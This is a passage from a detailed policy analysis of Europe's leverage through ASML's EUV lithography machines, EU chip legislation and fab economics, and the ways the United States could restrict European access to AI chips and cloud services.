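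The EU has less authority than either government. As Encompass points out, The Hague alone makes every decision about ASML and bears any retaliation. *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling* (Tordoir and Meyers, 2024) called for member states to give Brussels more power to protect them from American export controls. Bruegel prefers a compromise modelled on the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. National governments would still decide, but they would share information and consult each other, and the European Commission would give its opinion. One reason for caution about giving Brussels more power is that export controls depend on intelligence, which national services hold and Brussels mostly lacks.

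The Centre for Future Generations proposes moving decisions about Europe's most important chip technology to the EU level. It cites a workshop in which experts from ten European chip companies and research organisations scored the present system at 2.78 out of 10 and a unified one at 6.44. They also expected a unified system to more than double Europe's bargaining power with Washington. Ten organisations is a small sample, but the experts work with the rules professionally.

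### What would happen if the Netherlands stopped deliveries

Suppose Washington sharply limited sales of AI chips to Europe, and the Dutch government responded by refusing every licence for EUV machines bound for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

If ASML stopped deliveries, its customers would miss out on one EUV machine in the first week and 17 in the first quarter, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. After two years they would be missing about 140, or roughly 200 if ASML had otherwise increased output by 30% each year. Fabs already have around 350 EUV machines, so they would lose growth of perhaps 40% to 60% in their fleet over two years.

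None of this would reduce chip production at first, because engineers need months to install and adjust a new machine, and a wafer can then take up to six months to finish. Production might first be affected about a year after the ban. The ban would probably affect American fabs first, because TSMC in Arizona and Intel are still equipping new production lines. In Taiwan, TSMC could keep using the many machines it already has and move some capacity from phone processors to AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea would find it harder to expand their output of advanced memory.

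An export ban on new EUV machines would hurt ASML and the Netherlands for months before it hurt chip production elsewhere. The machines brought in about 35% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and that income would start to disappear in the first quarter of the ban.

If the Dutch government also stopped the supply of spare parts, software and repairs, the effect would come sooner, because EUV machines wear out their own parts. The mirror that collects the light lasts well over a year, but other parts fail without warning. If the mirrors last 18 months on average and the machines are of mixed ages, a sixth of the machines would need a new mirror within three months, and all of them within 18 months.

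| Time since the ban | New EUV machines only | Parts and servicing as well |
|---|---|---|
| One week | One machine missing; no effect on chip output | Fabs use parts in stock; a few broken machines may stay idle |
| Three months | About 17 machines missing; new American fabs fall behind schedule | About a sixth of machines need a new collector mirror; loss of output unknown |
| Two years | 140 to 200 machines missing; advanced chip output grows slowly | Every machine has needed major parts; severe losses likely, but their size is unknown |

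The servicing column is much less certain. The best comparison is IO+'s unsourced estimate that output at Chinese fabs with DUV machines would decline after 12 to 18 months without servicing. EUV machines are more delicate, so the decline would probably begin earlier. How much earlier depends on how many parts TSMC, Samsung and Intel keep in stock and how much their own engineers can repair. The Centre for Future Generations lists suspending maintenance among Europe's options but gives no timetable. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a forum post that proposes an EUV export ban, predicts that chip production would fade gradually but says it is uncertain how much maintenance matters.

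Dutch law might also leave gaps. The government can stop parts at the Dutch border, but American suppliers could send light-source components straight from California to Arizona or Taiwan. A Dutch minister probably couldn't forbid ASML's Taiwanese staff to repair a Taiwanese machine with parts they already have, either. A remote shutdown would avoid these problems. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says ASML has built a way to do this into its machines. If so, a shutdown could stop production at once, but ordering one against TSMC would be close to economic warfare.

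### Why Washington was not afraid

The 2022 to 2024 talks over DUV machines offer some evidence of how much leverage the Dutch have in practice. *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials, and some of what they describe looks like Dutch influence. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, partly to show the allies that it would accept losses too. The Dutch took months to introduce the controls they had agreed to, and even then let ASML continue some shipments until January 2024.

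The American and Dutch governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance. When American officials discovered how many machines were going to China, the Dutch revoked licences. One former official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". The Americans held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and also because foreign companies might have redesigned their products to avoid American parts. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

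The interviews are good evidence that ASML's monopoly alone did not frighten Washington. They are weaker evidence of how Washington would react to an explicit threat, since the Dutch never made one. They are also worrying for the Netherlands, because its main protection was American goodwill, which an administration less attached to alliances might not show.

If Europe seriously threatened to withhold ASML's machines, Washington could respond by withholding light sources, which would leave ASML with no EUV machines to sell to anyone. Nearly all of ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, so it can't replace them with European ones. ASML would also lose much of its revenue from servicing and upgrades, which was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ma. The losses would spread to ASML's suppliers, on which it spent €16 billion in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands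 and the rest of the EU.

Europe would also damage its own chip supply. If TSMC produced less, European companies would compete with larger American customers for fewer chips, and TSMC would have little reason to favour the Europeans. Washington could also retaliate in finance or defence. According to Van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024), American negotiators brought up US support for Ukraine during the DUV talks.

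Even a threat that Europe never carries out could give TSMC and the US government a reason to pay for substitutes. American start-ups would find it easier to raise money for new light sources and X-ray lithography, and China's effort to copy EUV would look more useful to other countries. Substitutes would take many years to develop, but leverage that Europe can use only once is worth less than a lasting monopoly. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) interprets a related objection, the criticism of EU chip controls by ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as a warning that no region controls enough of the supply chain to decide who gets what.

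### What a threat could still deter

A threat of retaliation can succeed without being carried out. If Washington saw even a small chance that cutting Europe off from AI chips would stop the supply of EUV machines, it might decide the risk was too great. A halt in EUV supply would eventually limit the supply of chips to Nvidia, Google and every other American company that orders advanced chips from TSMC.

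*Challenges to Chokepoints* describes such a confrontation as "mutually assured destruction at best". That is a reason not to start one, but the threat of mutual harm can also restrain both sides. The threat could plausibly deter the US from cutting Europe off completely, because Europe would then have less to lose by retaliating. It would be very unlikely to win a better tariff or slightly earlier deliveries from Nvidia, because nobody would believe that the Dutch would wreck their largest company over that.

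According to the same post, a middle-sized country needs a product that the great power cannot replace to have real bargaining power. Losing that product must hurt the great power more than the country that withholds it, and the smaller country must be able to survive the response. ASML's machines are hard to replace, and withholding them might well cost the United States, whose technology companies have staked so much on AI, more dollars than it would cost the Netherlands. But the Netherlands is much smaller and has fewer ways to absorb its losses or retaliate, so it would probably give in first.

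The Centre for Future Generations agrees that a ban on EUV or DUV exports is a last resort and not credible in most trade disputes. It wants Europe to prepare smaller steps:

- limiting access to European research programmes
- restricting licences for European technology
- controlling exports of chemicals for chipmaking and of parts such as vacuum valves and special optics
- suspending maintenance of installed ASML machines

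It would also create a fund to compensate companies for their losses. Most of these steps would be easier to threaten than a full ban, because governments could apply them narrowly and reverse them quickly. Suspending maintenance seems to be an exception, because it could reduce chip production sooner than a ban on new machines, and the US government might well regard it as the more serious attack.

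Europe could use ASML more easily against China. When Beijing restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explored limiting sales of DUV machines in response, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban*. The United States would welcome such limits, so ASML's dependence on light sources from San Diego would not be an obstacle. China could still retaliate, as it did over Nexperia. And if the MATCH Act ended most DUV sales and servicing in China, Europe would have much less to withhold in a later dispute with Beijing.

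The Dutch could also threaten to sell more to China. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* suggests that hinting at a break with the US over China could give them influence in Washington. This would cost ASML nothing and might earn it money, but the US could block such sales itself.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law for responding to economic pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect at the end of 2023. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* describes its purposes as discouraging coercion, bringing the other country to the table and providing countermeasures such as tariffs. The procedure has four main steps:

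1. The European Commission investigates, normally within four months, whether a foreign country is using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where national governments vote, to confirm the finding. They have eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission negotiates with the foreign country, usually for up to six months.
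4. If the talks fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and member states vote again.

Confirming the finding takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single country has a veto, but Germany and Italy have almost a third of the population between them, so they could block a decision with the help of a few smaller states.

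The countermeasures can include limits on services and on exports, even of goods that already need an export licence. In principle, the instrument could therefore cover both ASML's deliveries and its repairs. It would give the EU a say that it lacks in ordinary licensing, and the other member states would share responsibility for the decision with the Netherlands.

Whether the instrument applies depends on the foreign country's purpose. The MATCH Act seems to fit well, since it aims to change the export policy of the Netherlands and other allies. A limit on AI chip sales to Europe is a harder case. The Centre for Future Generations doubts that the instrument would cover a restriction that Washington justified by national security, because the EU would have to prove that it was meant to influence European policy. So the instrument may not protect Europe against the cut-off that advocates of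 indispensability fear most.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is also slow. The Centre estimates that the process can take nearly a year. If the president signed the MATCH Act on 20 December 2026 and the Commission opened a case that day, the normal timetable would give the Council until the second half of June 2027 to confirm the coercion, about a month after the allies' deadline. The Commission could work faster, and it could start before the signing because the instrument also covers threats. The Centre prefers a separate mechanism for chips that can respond within days, with some responses approved in advance for emergencies such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

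Van der Lugt called on member states in 2024 to consider the instrument. She argued that Dutch export controls were a national matter until Washington overruled them in October 2023, which turned the dispute into one about trade, an EU responsibility. But she also recalled that the largest member states had given the Dutch little support, because they were more worried about American subsidies that threatened their carmakers. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI researchers, Washington rations access to advanced AI in 2029 and the EU tries to use the instrument, but the vote plausibly falls short of a qualified majority. Two years later, the White House tries to seize control of ASML itself.

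*Europe 2031* proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something that AI developers need, and together they could demand access to advanced AI or insist on safer models. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and South Korea makes memory, so their participation would make an embargo harder to get round. The coalition would also require several close American allies to risk a confrontation at the same time.

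### Using EUV machines to limit AI

Some campaigners want to use ASML to slow the development of AI, whoever develops it. On 13 December 2025 about 25 people joined a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam. PauseAI wants the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own business customers. The last condition is essential because TSMC does not train large AI models. TSMC would have to impose the conditions on Nvidia, Nvidia on the cloud companies, and the cloud companies on the AI developers.

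Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a related proposal in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, mainly with Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab, in mind. They would reserve ASML's most advanced machines for organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. In *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, Van Gerven (2026) shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI.

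A ban on new EUV machines would work much better against Terafab than against TSMC, because Terafab is a newcomer and has none already. The ban would do little about the AI chips that existing fabs can already make. The US government would surely treat a Dutch decision to block Terafab, an American project, as an attack on American industry. The Dutch would also face many of the same obstacles as in a trade dispute, without any promise that another country would join them.

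Proposals for a treaty avoid most of this difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the most dangerous AI development. Other states with "specific leverage over AI development" might later join its executive council, and the Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that countries with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate limits on the computing power used for AI, and that members use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that don't join. The Dutch would then have American and Chinese support when they refused licences. A ban on new machines could still work even if it took effect slowly, because a treaty is meant to last for years.

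## Could Europe make its own AI chips?

In September 2026 Frank Heemskerk, ASML's head of public affairs, said the company had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year (Shilov, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later ASML announced record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up*, 2026).

Europe has been a small market for ASML in recent years. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi ASML ne vend plus aucune machine en Europe* (2026) puts Europe's share of ASML's sales at 2% in 2022, 4% in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 1% in 2025. These figures may overstate Europe's share, because ASML groups Europe with the Middle East and Africa, a region that includes Intel's large fabs in Israel.

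According to *ASML Q3 2025 slides*, ASML sorts its sales by where it ships the machines, so the figures show where chipmakers are adding capacity. They are a poor guide to where chips are made now, because fabs keep lithography machines for decades. Customers also order long in advance, so a half-year without deliveries can still include new orders, contrary to what Actu Alt Plus assumes. A plant under construction in Dresden needs lithography machines before it can open, so ASML's European sales should recover soon, but the plant will not make advanced AI chips.

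### What Europe can make today

Europe's most advanced chip technology is at imec, a research centre in Leuven. Imec uses ASML's newest machines to work on processes below 2 nanometres, several years ahead of those in commercial production. It makes test wafers for chipmakers from around the world, which take the results back to their own factories.

| Site | Owner | Most advanced process | Output |
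|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, Belgium | imec | Below 2 nm | Test wafers |
| Leixlip, Ireland | Intel | Intel 4 and Intel 3, close to TSMC's 5-nm class | Intel's processors |
| Dresden, due to open in 2027 | TSMC (70%); Bosch, Infineon and NXP (10% each) | 12 nm | Chips for cars and industry |
| Dresden | GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | Chips for cars, phones and industry |
| Crolles, France | STMicroelectronics | 28 nm | Chips for cars and industry |

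The TSMC-led plant in Dresden will cost more than €10 billion, half of it from the German government, and should eventually process 40,000 wafers a month. It will make chips on 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre processes. Nvidia last used a 12-nanometre process for its leading AI chip in 2017, with the V100, which had 21 billion transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B300 is about the same size as the V100 but has roughly 100 billion. Dresden's customers don't need such dense chips. A car's brake controller, for example, has to be cheap and work reliably for 15 years.

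Intel's plant at Leixlip, near Dublin, is the exception. It has used EUV machines in volume production since 2023, although Actu Alt Plus says that no European fab does. Its processes are close enough to the B300's that it could plausibly make the silicon for an AI chip. But a chip designed for TSMC would need much of its design redone for Intel's process, which takes a year or more. Intel itself had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 AI chip. Leixlip also belongs to an American company, in which the US government bought a stake of about 10% in 2025, so the plant helps Europe more with where its chips are made than with who controls their production.

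Making the processor is also only part of making an AI chip. Europe makes no high-bandwidth memory. Its last big producer of DRAM, the type of memory used in it, was Qimonda of Munich, which went bankrupt in 2009. Europe also has no large plant for the packaging that joins memory and processor. In 2024 the European Commission approved €1.3 billion of Italian aid for an advanced packaging plant that the Singaporean company Silicon Box planned in Novara. Without such plants, a European fab would have to send its wafers to Asia for packaging, much as Nexperia sent its wafers to China.

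### Magdeburg and the first Chips Act

Europe's best chance of a second leading-edge site was Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. In March 2022, Intel announced plans for two fabs there, costing €17 billion. By mid-2023 the cost had risen to €30 billion, and the German government had promised almost €10 billion of it. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, together with a packaging and testing plant in Poland.

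The main reason was a lack of customers, which Germany's offer to pay a third of the construction bill did not solve. Intel had planned to become a contract manufacturer like TSMC and fill the new fabs with other companies' chips, but few large orders came. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive the following spring, said the company had invested too much, too early, without enough demand.

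Magdeburg was to have been the flagship of the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The act funded research, allowed governments to subsidise factories that were the first of their kind in Europe, and set up a system for monitoring shortages. Belga News Agency's *EU's microchip strategy "needs urgent reality check", says Court of Auditors* puts the expected investment at €86 billion. Most of that was to come from national governments and companies, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Microchips* (2025) explains, so Brussels had set a target it could not reach with its own money.

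The act's 20% target refers to the value of what the Council of the European Union calls "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors". The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) calls the target "overly ambitious" and highly unlikely to be met. The auditors rely on the Commission's own July 2024 forecast of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022, according to EUbusiness.

A growing market makes the target much harder to reach. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal to replace the first act, cites worldwide chip revenue of $701 billion in 2025 and a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. To go from a tenth of the market in 2025 to a fifth in 2030, European output would have to rise from about $70 billion to $320 billion, more than quadrupling in five years.

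The proposal says that the EU "produces" less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, but according to a footnote, the figure counts the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, including those that sell equipment, materials and design software. It therefore includes ASML's sales of machines to Taiwan but excludes processors that Intel makes in Ireland. This makes it a poor guide to how many chips Europe could make in an emergency.

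The European Commission still considers the first act a partial success. It counts five pilot lines, where companies can try out new processes before building a factory, and €52 billion of public and private money committed to production sites. At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in that year alone. In its evaluation, the Commission also concedes that the loss or delay of major projects shows that sovereignty "has not yet materially improved". Three months before Intel gave up Magdeburg, the auditors warned, according to EUbusiness, that one cancelled project can set back the whole sector because Europe concentrates its support on a few large companies.

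### Chips Act 2.0

The new proposal, from June 2026, puts more weight on demand. According to WinFuture's *ASML schlägt Alarm* (2026), Heemskerk also suggested that European governments and companies pool their demand for cloud services and data centres, which would create a market for chip designers and eventually for fabs. The Commission hopes that the data centres it wants to promote through CADA will create such a market. It also plans competitions for new chips and forums that bring buyers and makers together. Public bodies that buy equipment for critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price, but they would not have to, and few of them buy enough advanced chips to matter to a fab.

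On the supply side, the Commission could name multi-country "strategic projects", which would get faster permits and might receive EU money. National subsidies for first-of-a-kind projects could cover more of the supply chain, including packaging, materials, equipment and some chip design. The highest priority is a plant that would make leading-edge chips, including AI chips, and package them on the same site. The Commission thinks pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

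The crisis powers would work in stages:

1. A national authority that sees a serious shortage coming alerts the Commission, which calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, made up of national representatives.
2. The Commission may ask companies for information and talk to foreign governments.
3. If the shortage is already doing severe damage to critical sectors such as health care or defence, the Council can declare a crisis for up to 12 months. (One passage of the proposal gives this decision to the Commission, but the text also says that the procedure is unchanged from 2023, when it belonged to the Council.)
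4. The Commission can then demand production data, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and order some fabs to serve crisis-critical customers first, even if that means breaking other contracts.

These powers would do almost nothing for the supply of AI chips. The Commission could perhaps make the Dresden plant fill a hospital supplier's order before a carmaker's, but it would have no authority over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. In a shortage of AI chips, it could use only joint purchasing and diplomacy.

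The proposal provides almost none of the €120 billion that the Commission wants for chips. It budgets about €70 million for a platform where companies would share supply-chain data, plus extra staff. Funding for the strategic projects would have to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation, and from national governments and investors.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's analysis, rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. It wanted to know how much capacity Europe has and needs, how much sovereignty the Commission is seeking for each type of chip, and what the plan would cost. It accepted a revised version in March but still found too little analysis of the risk that money would go to the wrong projects, which seems the right concern after Intel cancelled its Magdeburg plant.

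Fouquet had a similar worry a few days after the proposal appeared, when he objected to officials steering projects and directing supplies. The proposal already included the European Commission's defence. Forced priority orders would apply only in a declared crisis, and mainly to fabs that had accepted the possibility in return for public support or official recognition. A company could ask for a review if an order placed an unreasonable burden on it, and would not owe damages to customers whose orders it delayed as a result. The Commission also considered relying on better general conditions and foreign investors, without EU money for large-scale manufacturing, but decided that this would not reduce dependence enough.

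The defence of the crisis powers is fairly convincing, at least for the car and industrial chips that European fabs do make. Fouquet has the better argument so far on the choice of projects, because the Commission has not shown who would buy the chips from its top-priority plant.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law. The British industry body techUK expects significant changes before it passes, according to its analysis *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (WiredGov, 2026). The process was still at an early stage in late 2026. The Committee of the Regions, which only gives advice, had provisionally scheduled its opinion for the first days of December, according to EPP-CoR's *Chips Act 2.0*.

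### European designers and their manufacturers

European companies do design processors for AI, though few have shipped any in quantity.

| Company | Product | Progress | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore, United Kingdom | Chips for training and running models in data centres | On sale from 2018; SoftBank of Japan bought the company in 2024 | TSMC |
| Axelera AI, Netherlands | Metis, for running models in cameras and machines | On sale | TSMC, 12 nm |
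| SiPearl, France | Rhea1, a general processor for supercomputers | Design went to the fab in 2025 | TSMC, 6 nm |
| VSORA, France | Jotunn8, for running models in data centres | Design finished in 2025 | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Openchip, Spain | AI processors based on the open RISC-V standard | In development | No volume production yet |

Metis has the clearest commercial record of any chip from a company still in European hands, though it isn't meant to compete with Nvidia's large chips. It does 8-bit arithmetic at about a tenth of the speed of an H100, but it uses far less electricity, which makes it suitable for a factory camera. Metis is made on a 12-nanometre process, so the Dresden plant might one day be able to produce it.

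SiPearl's history shows how long a first chip can take. The company started in 2019 with EU support and hoped to deliver its chip, Rhea1, within about three years. Rhea1 is meant mainly for JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, in the German town of Jülich. JUPITER has been running since 2025 and gets nearly all its AI computing power from some 24,000 Nvidia chips.

VSORA comes closest to offering what a European AI data centre would need. If its Jotunn8 chip works well and programmers adopt it, some European buyers could run their models without Nvidia. But the chip would still depend on the same limited supply of TSMC wafers and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's chips.

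### What one leading-edge fab would take

The Commission gives €20 billion as an example of what an advanced fab costs. That is in line with Intel's €30 billion for two at Magdeburg, but probably low for a newcomer. Rapidus, which Japan set up in 2022 to return to leading-edge chipmaking, estimated it would need about ¥5 trillion, nearly €30 billion, to reach mass production. It licensed its basic technology from IBM. Europe would need a similar partner, because imec's research is not a finished production process.

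Suppose the €20 billion buys a fab that can process 30,000 wafers a month. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, it would make 600,000 EUV exposures a month. An ASML machine running day and night at half its rated speed, to allow for maintenance and slower exposures, can make about 80,000. The fab would therefore need eight machines, which would cost around €2 billion in total, so a discount from ASML could cut the bill by at most a tenth.

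The fab could hardly produce chips in volume before 2032. If a firm decision to build it came at the end of 2027, construction would finish in late 2031, assuming it took the four years that Fouquet considers normal in Europe. Engineers would then need a year or more to get most of the chips on each wafer to work. TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production, even though it had already mastered the process in Taiwan. Faster permits would help a little. The European Commission estimates that permits and design for an advanced fab take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, adding about €625 million (3%) to the cost of a €20 billion project.

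Finding enough customers is a much bigger problem. A wafer has room for about 60 pieces of silicon of the size used in the B300. If 80% work and each B300 uses two, one wafer yields 24 chips, and the fab could make about 8.6 million a year. It could supply an AI gigafactory with 100,000 chips in a little over four days. Matching the EU's entire current stock of AI computing power, roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, would take less than a month, since each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

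European demand will be much larger by 2032, but even if Europeans bought ten times their present stock every year, all from this one fab, their orders would fill it for only about eight months of the year. Most of the other customers would have to be American, since the United States buys most of the world's advanced chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Apple would compare the European price with TSMC's.

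The cost per wafer depends on how full the fab is. Spreading the €20 billion for construction and equipment over five years gives €4 billion a year, or about €11,000 per wafer at a full output of 360,000 a year. Industry estimates put TSMC's price for a 3-nanometre-class wafer at around $20,000, roughly €17,000. At that price, a full fab would have about €6,000 per wafer left for wages, electricity, chemicals and research, which is tight. At half capacity, construction and equipment alone would cost €22,000 per wafer, and the fab would lose money on every wafer it sold. A €10 billion subsidy would cut that to €11,000, but the owner would need billions more every few years to keep up with new processes.

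Governments might accept such losses to secure their supply, and they could then build a smaller fab. One that processes 5,000 wafers a month could still make 1.4 million large AI chips a year, enough for 14 gigafactories. Each chip would cost much more, because a fab of any size needs many of the same machines and most of the same engineering. Someone would also have to package the chips, and they would need about 11 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year, eight for each chip, from South Korea or the United States.

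## Could the United States cut Europe off from chips, clouds or models?

The US government has legal ways to restrict the American chips, clouds and AI models that Europe relies on. It could ban access entirely, delay it, ration it or attach conditions to it. The damage, and how soon Europe would feel it, would depend on whether the restrictions applied to chips, clouds or models.

### Chips

The US government could stop AI chips from reaching Europe without a new law. American export controls already cover Nvidia's best chips, even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The Commerce Department can change who needs a licence by issuing a regulation, which usually gives companies some time to prepare. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).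 The department has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and one about Europe could halt Nvidia's shipments there within a day.

The United States came closest to limiting Europe's chip purchases in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, could buy chips without limit. The other 17, listed in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), included Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal. They were in a middle group with most of the world and faced quotas. China, Russia and about 20 other countries could not buy advanced AI chips.

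The Polish Institute of International Affairs describes the quotas in PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). For the years 2025 to 2027, they allowed:

- about 50,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 for each country in the middle group
- about 100,000 if the country's government signed a technology security agreement with Washington
- about 320,000 for a company with a special American certificate, on top of the country's quota
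- orders of up to 1,700 chips by a single buyer, which did not count towards the quota

Poland had only about 5,000 advanced chips at the time, so PISM expected little harm at first. But an AI gigafactory needs at least 100,000. To build one, Poland would have had to sign the agreement and use its whole quota on a single site, or find an operator with a certificate. Companies from the unrestricted countries could also put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country in the middle group, which gave them a reason to build in Frankfurt rather than Warsaw.

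The official purpose was to keep advanced chips away from China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies might rent. European officials did not see why this required limiting how many chips Portugal could buy. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of artificial divisions in the single market. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that researchers feared for their plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

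The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, which supports the view that commercial interests restrain Washington. But the government still has the legal power to restrict chip exports. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reports that the Commerce Department said it would issue a replacement rule but gave no date.

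Three months later, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, as part of a trade deal set out in a joint statement with Washington on 21 August 2025. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States promised to try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. The $40 billion would buy a million B300s at an assumed $40,000 each, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the EU's present stock. The pledge has no deadline and does not bind the companies that would have to place the orders. It gives American chipmakers another reason to want an open European market, but it also commits the EU to more of the dependence its sovereignty package is supposed to reduce.

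The defence package that includes the MATCH Act also contains two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act is aimed at China and other countries of concern, and Reiners expects Europeans to keep buying Nvidia chips. The Chip Security Act could affect European data centres more directly. According to *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* (Stan, 2026), it would give the Commerce Department a year to demand proof that chips sold abroad have not been smuggled, for example through audits or location checks. Those checks could apply to chips that have been running in Frankfurt for years.

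A location check can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can prove that a chip is not in Shenzhen, but it can't identify the building the chip is in.

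The check does not disable chips. If a later rule required them to stop working after a failed check, Washington would gain a power over installed chips that it does not have today. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one.

### What installed chips still need

A European data centre could keep running its models the day after a US ban, because Nvidia's chips work without outside authorisation and the software that controls them is installed on the same server. But it would stop receiving software updates that fix security holes and support new kinds of models. Nvidia also sells some of its business software by subscription, and a ban could prevent European customers from renewing. Open-source tools can replace some of Nvidia's software, but programmers would struggle to fix faults in code that only Nvidia can read.

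Spare parts would run short more gradually. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives a rough idea of how often AI chips fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times, equivalent to about 6% of the chips a year. Many faults do not ruin a chip, so permanent losses were probably lower. Even at 6% a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips and no replacements would still have about 83,000 after three years.

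Its owner would worry more about falling behind. A competitor that replaced its H100s with B300s would get 2.5 times the computing power from the same number of chips, and newer generations will widen the gap. European companies could keep using existing models for years, but they would soon struggle to train large new ones. Planned gigafactories would suffer first, because they have no chips yet.

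### Clouds

A cloud provider can lock a customer out within minutes. A foreign government could also demand the customer's data while the service keeps running. These two dangers arise from different American laws, though European politicians often mention them together.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 governs American investigators' access to data. With it, Congress settled a dispute that began in 2013, when investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and Microsoft fought the demand to the Supreme Court. Under the act, investigators with a warrant or another legal order can require a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. The provider can contest the order.

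In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft would resist unfounded requests but would have to comply with valid ones.

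Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the key themselves. This is harder with AI, because the chips normally have to work on readable data. Newer processors can shield data while they work on it, but customers then have to trust the design of an American chip.

Unlike the CLOUD Act, sanctions can require companies to stop a service. When the US government puts a person or organisation on its sanctions list, American companies usually have to stop serving them at once. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider.

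Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The court as a whole kept its service, but Khan lost his access in both accounts. They differ on how much of that was Microsoft's decision.

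The United States later sanctioned judges too. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde that he had lost his accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

European law can also cause customers elsewhere to lose services. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, then restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case suggests that a provider worried about sanctions may suspend a service before anyone has established that the law requires it.

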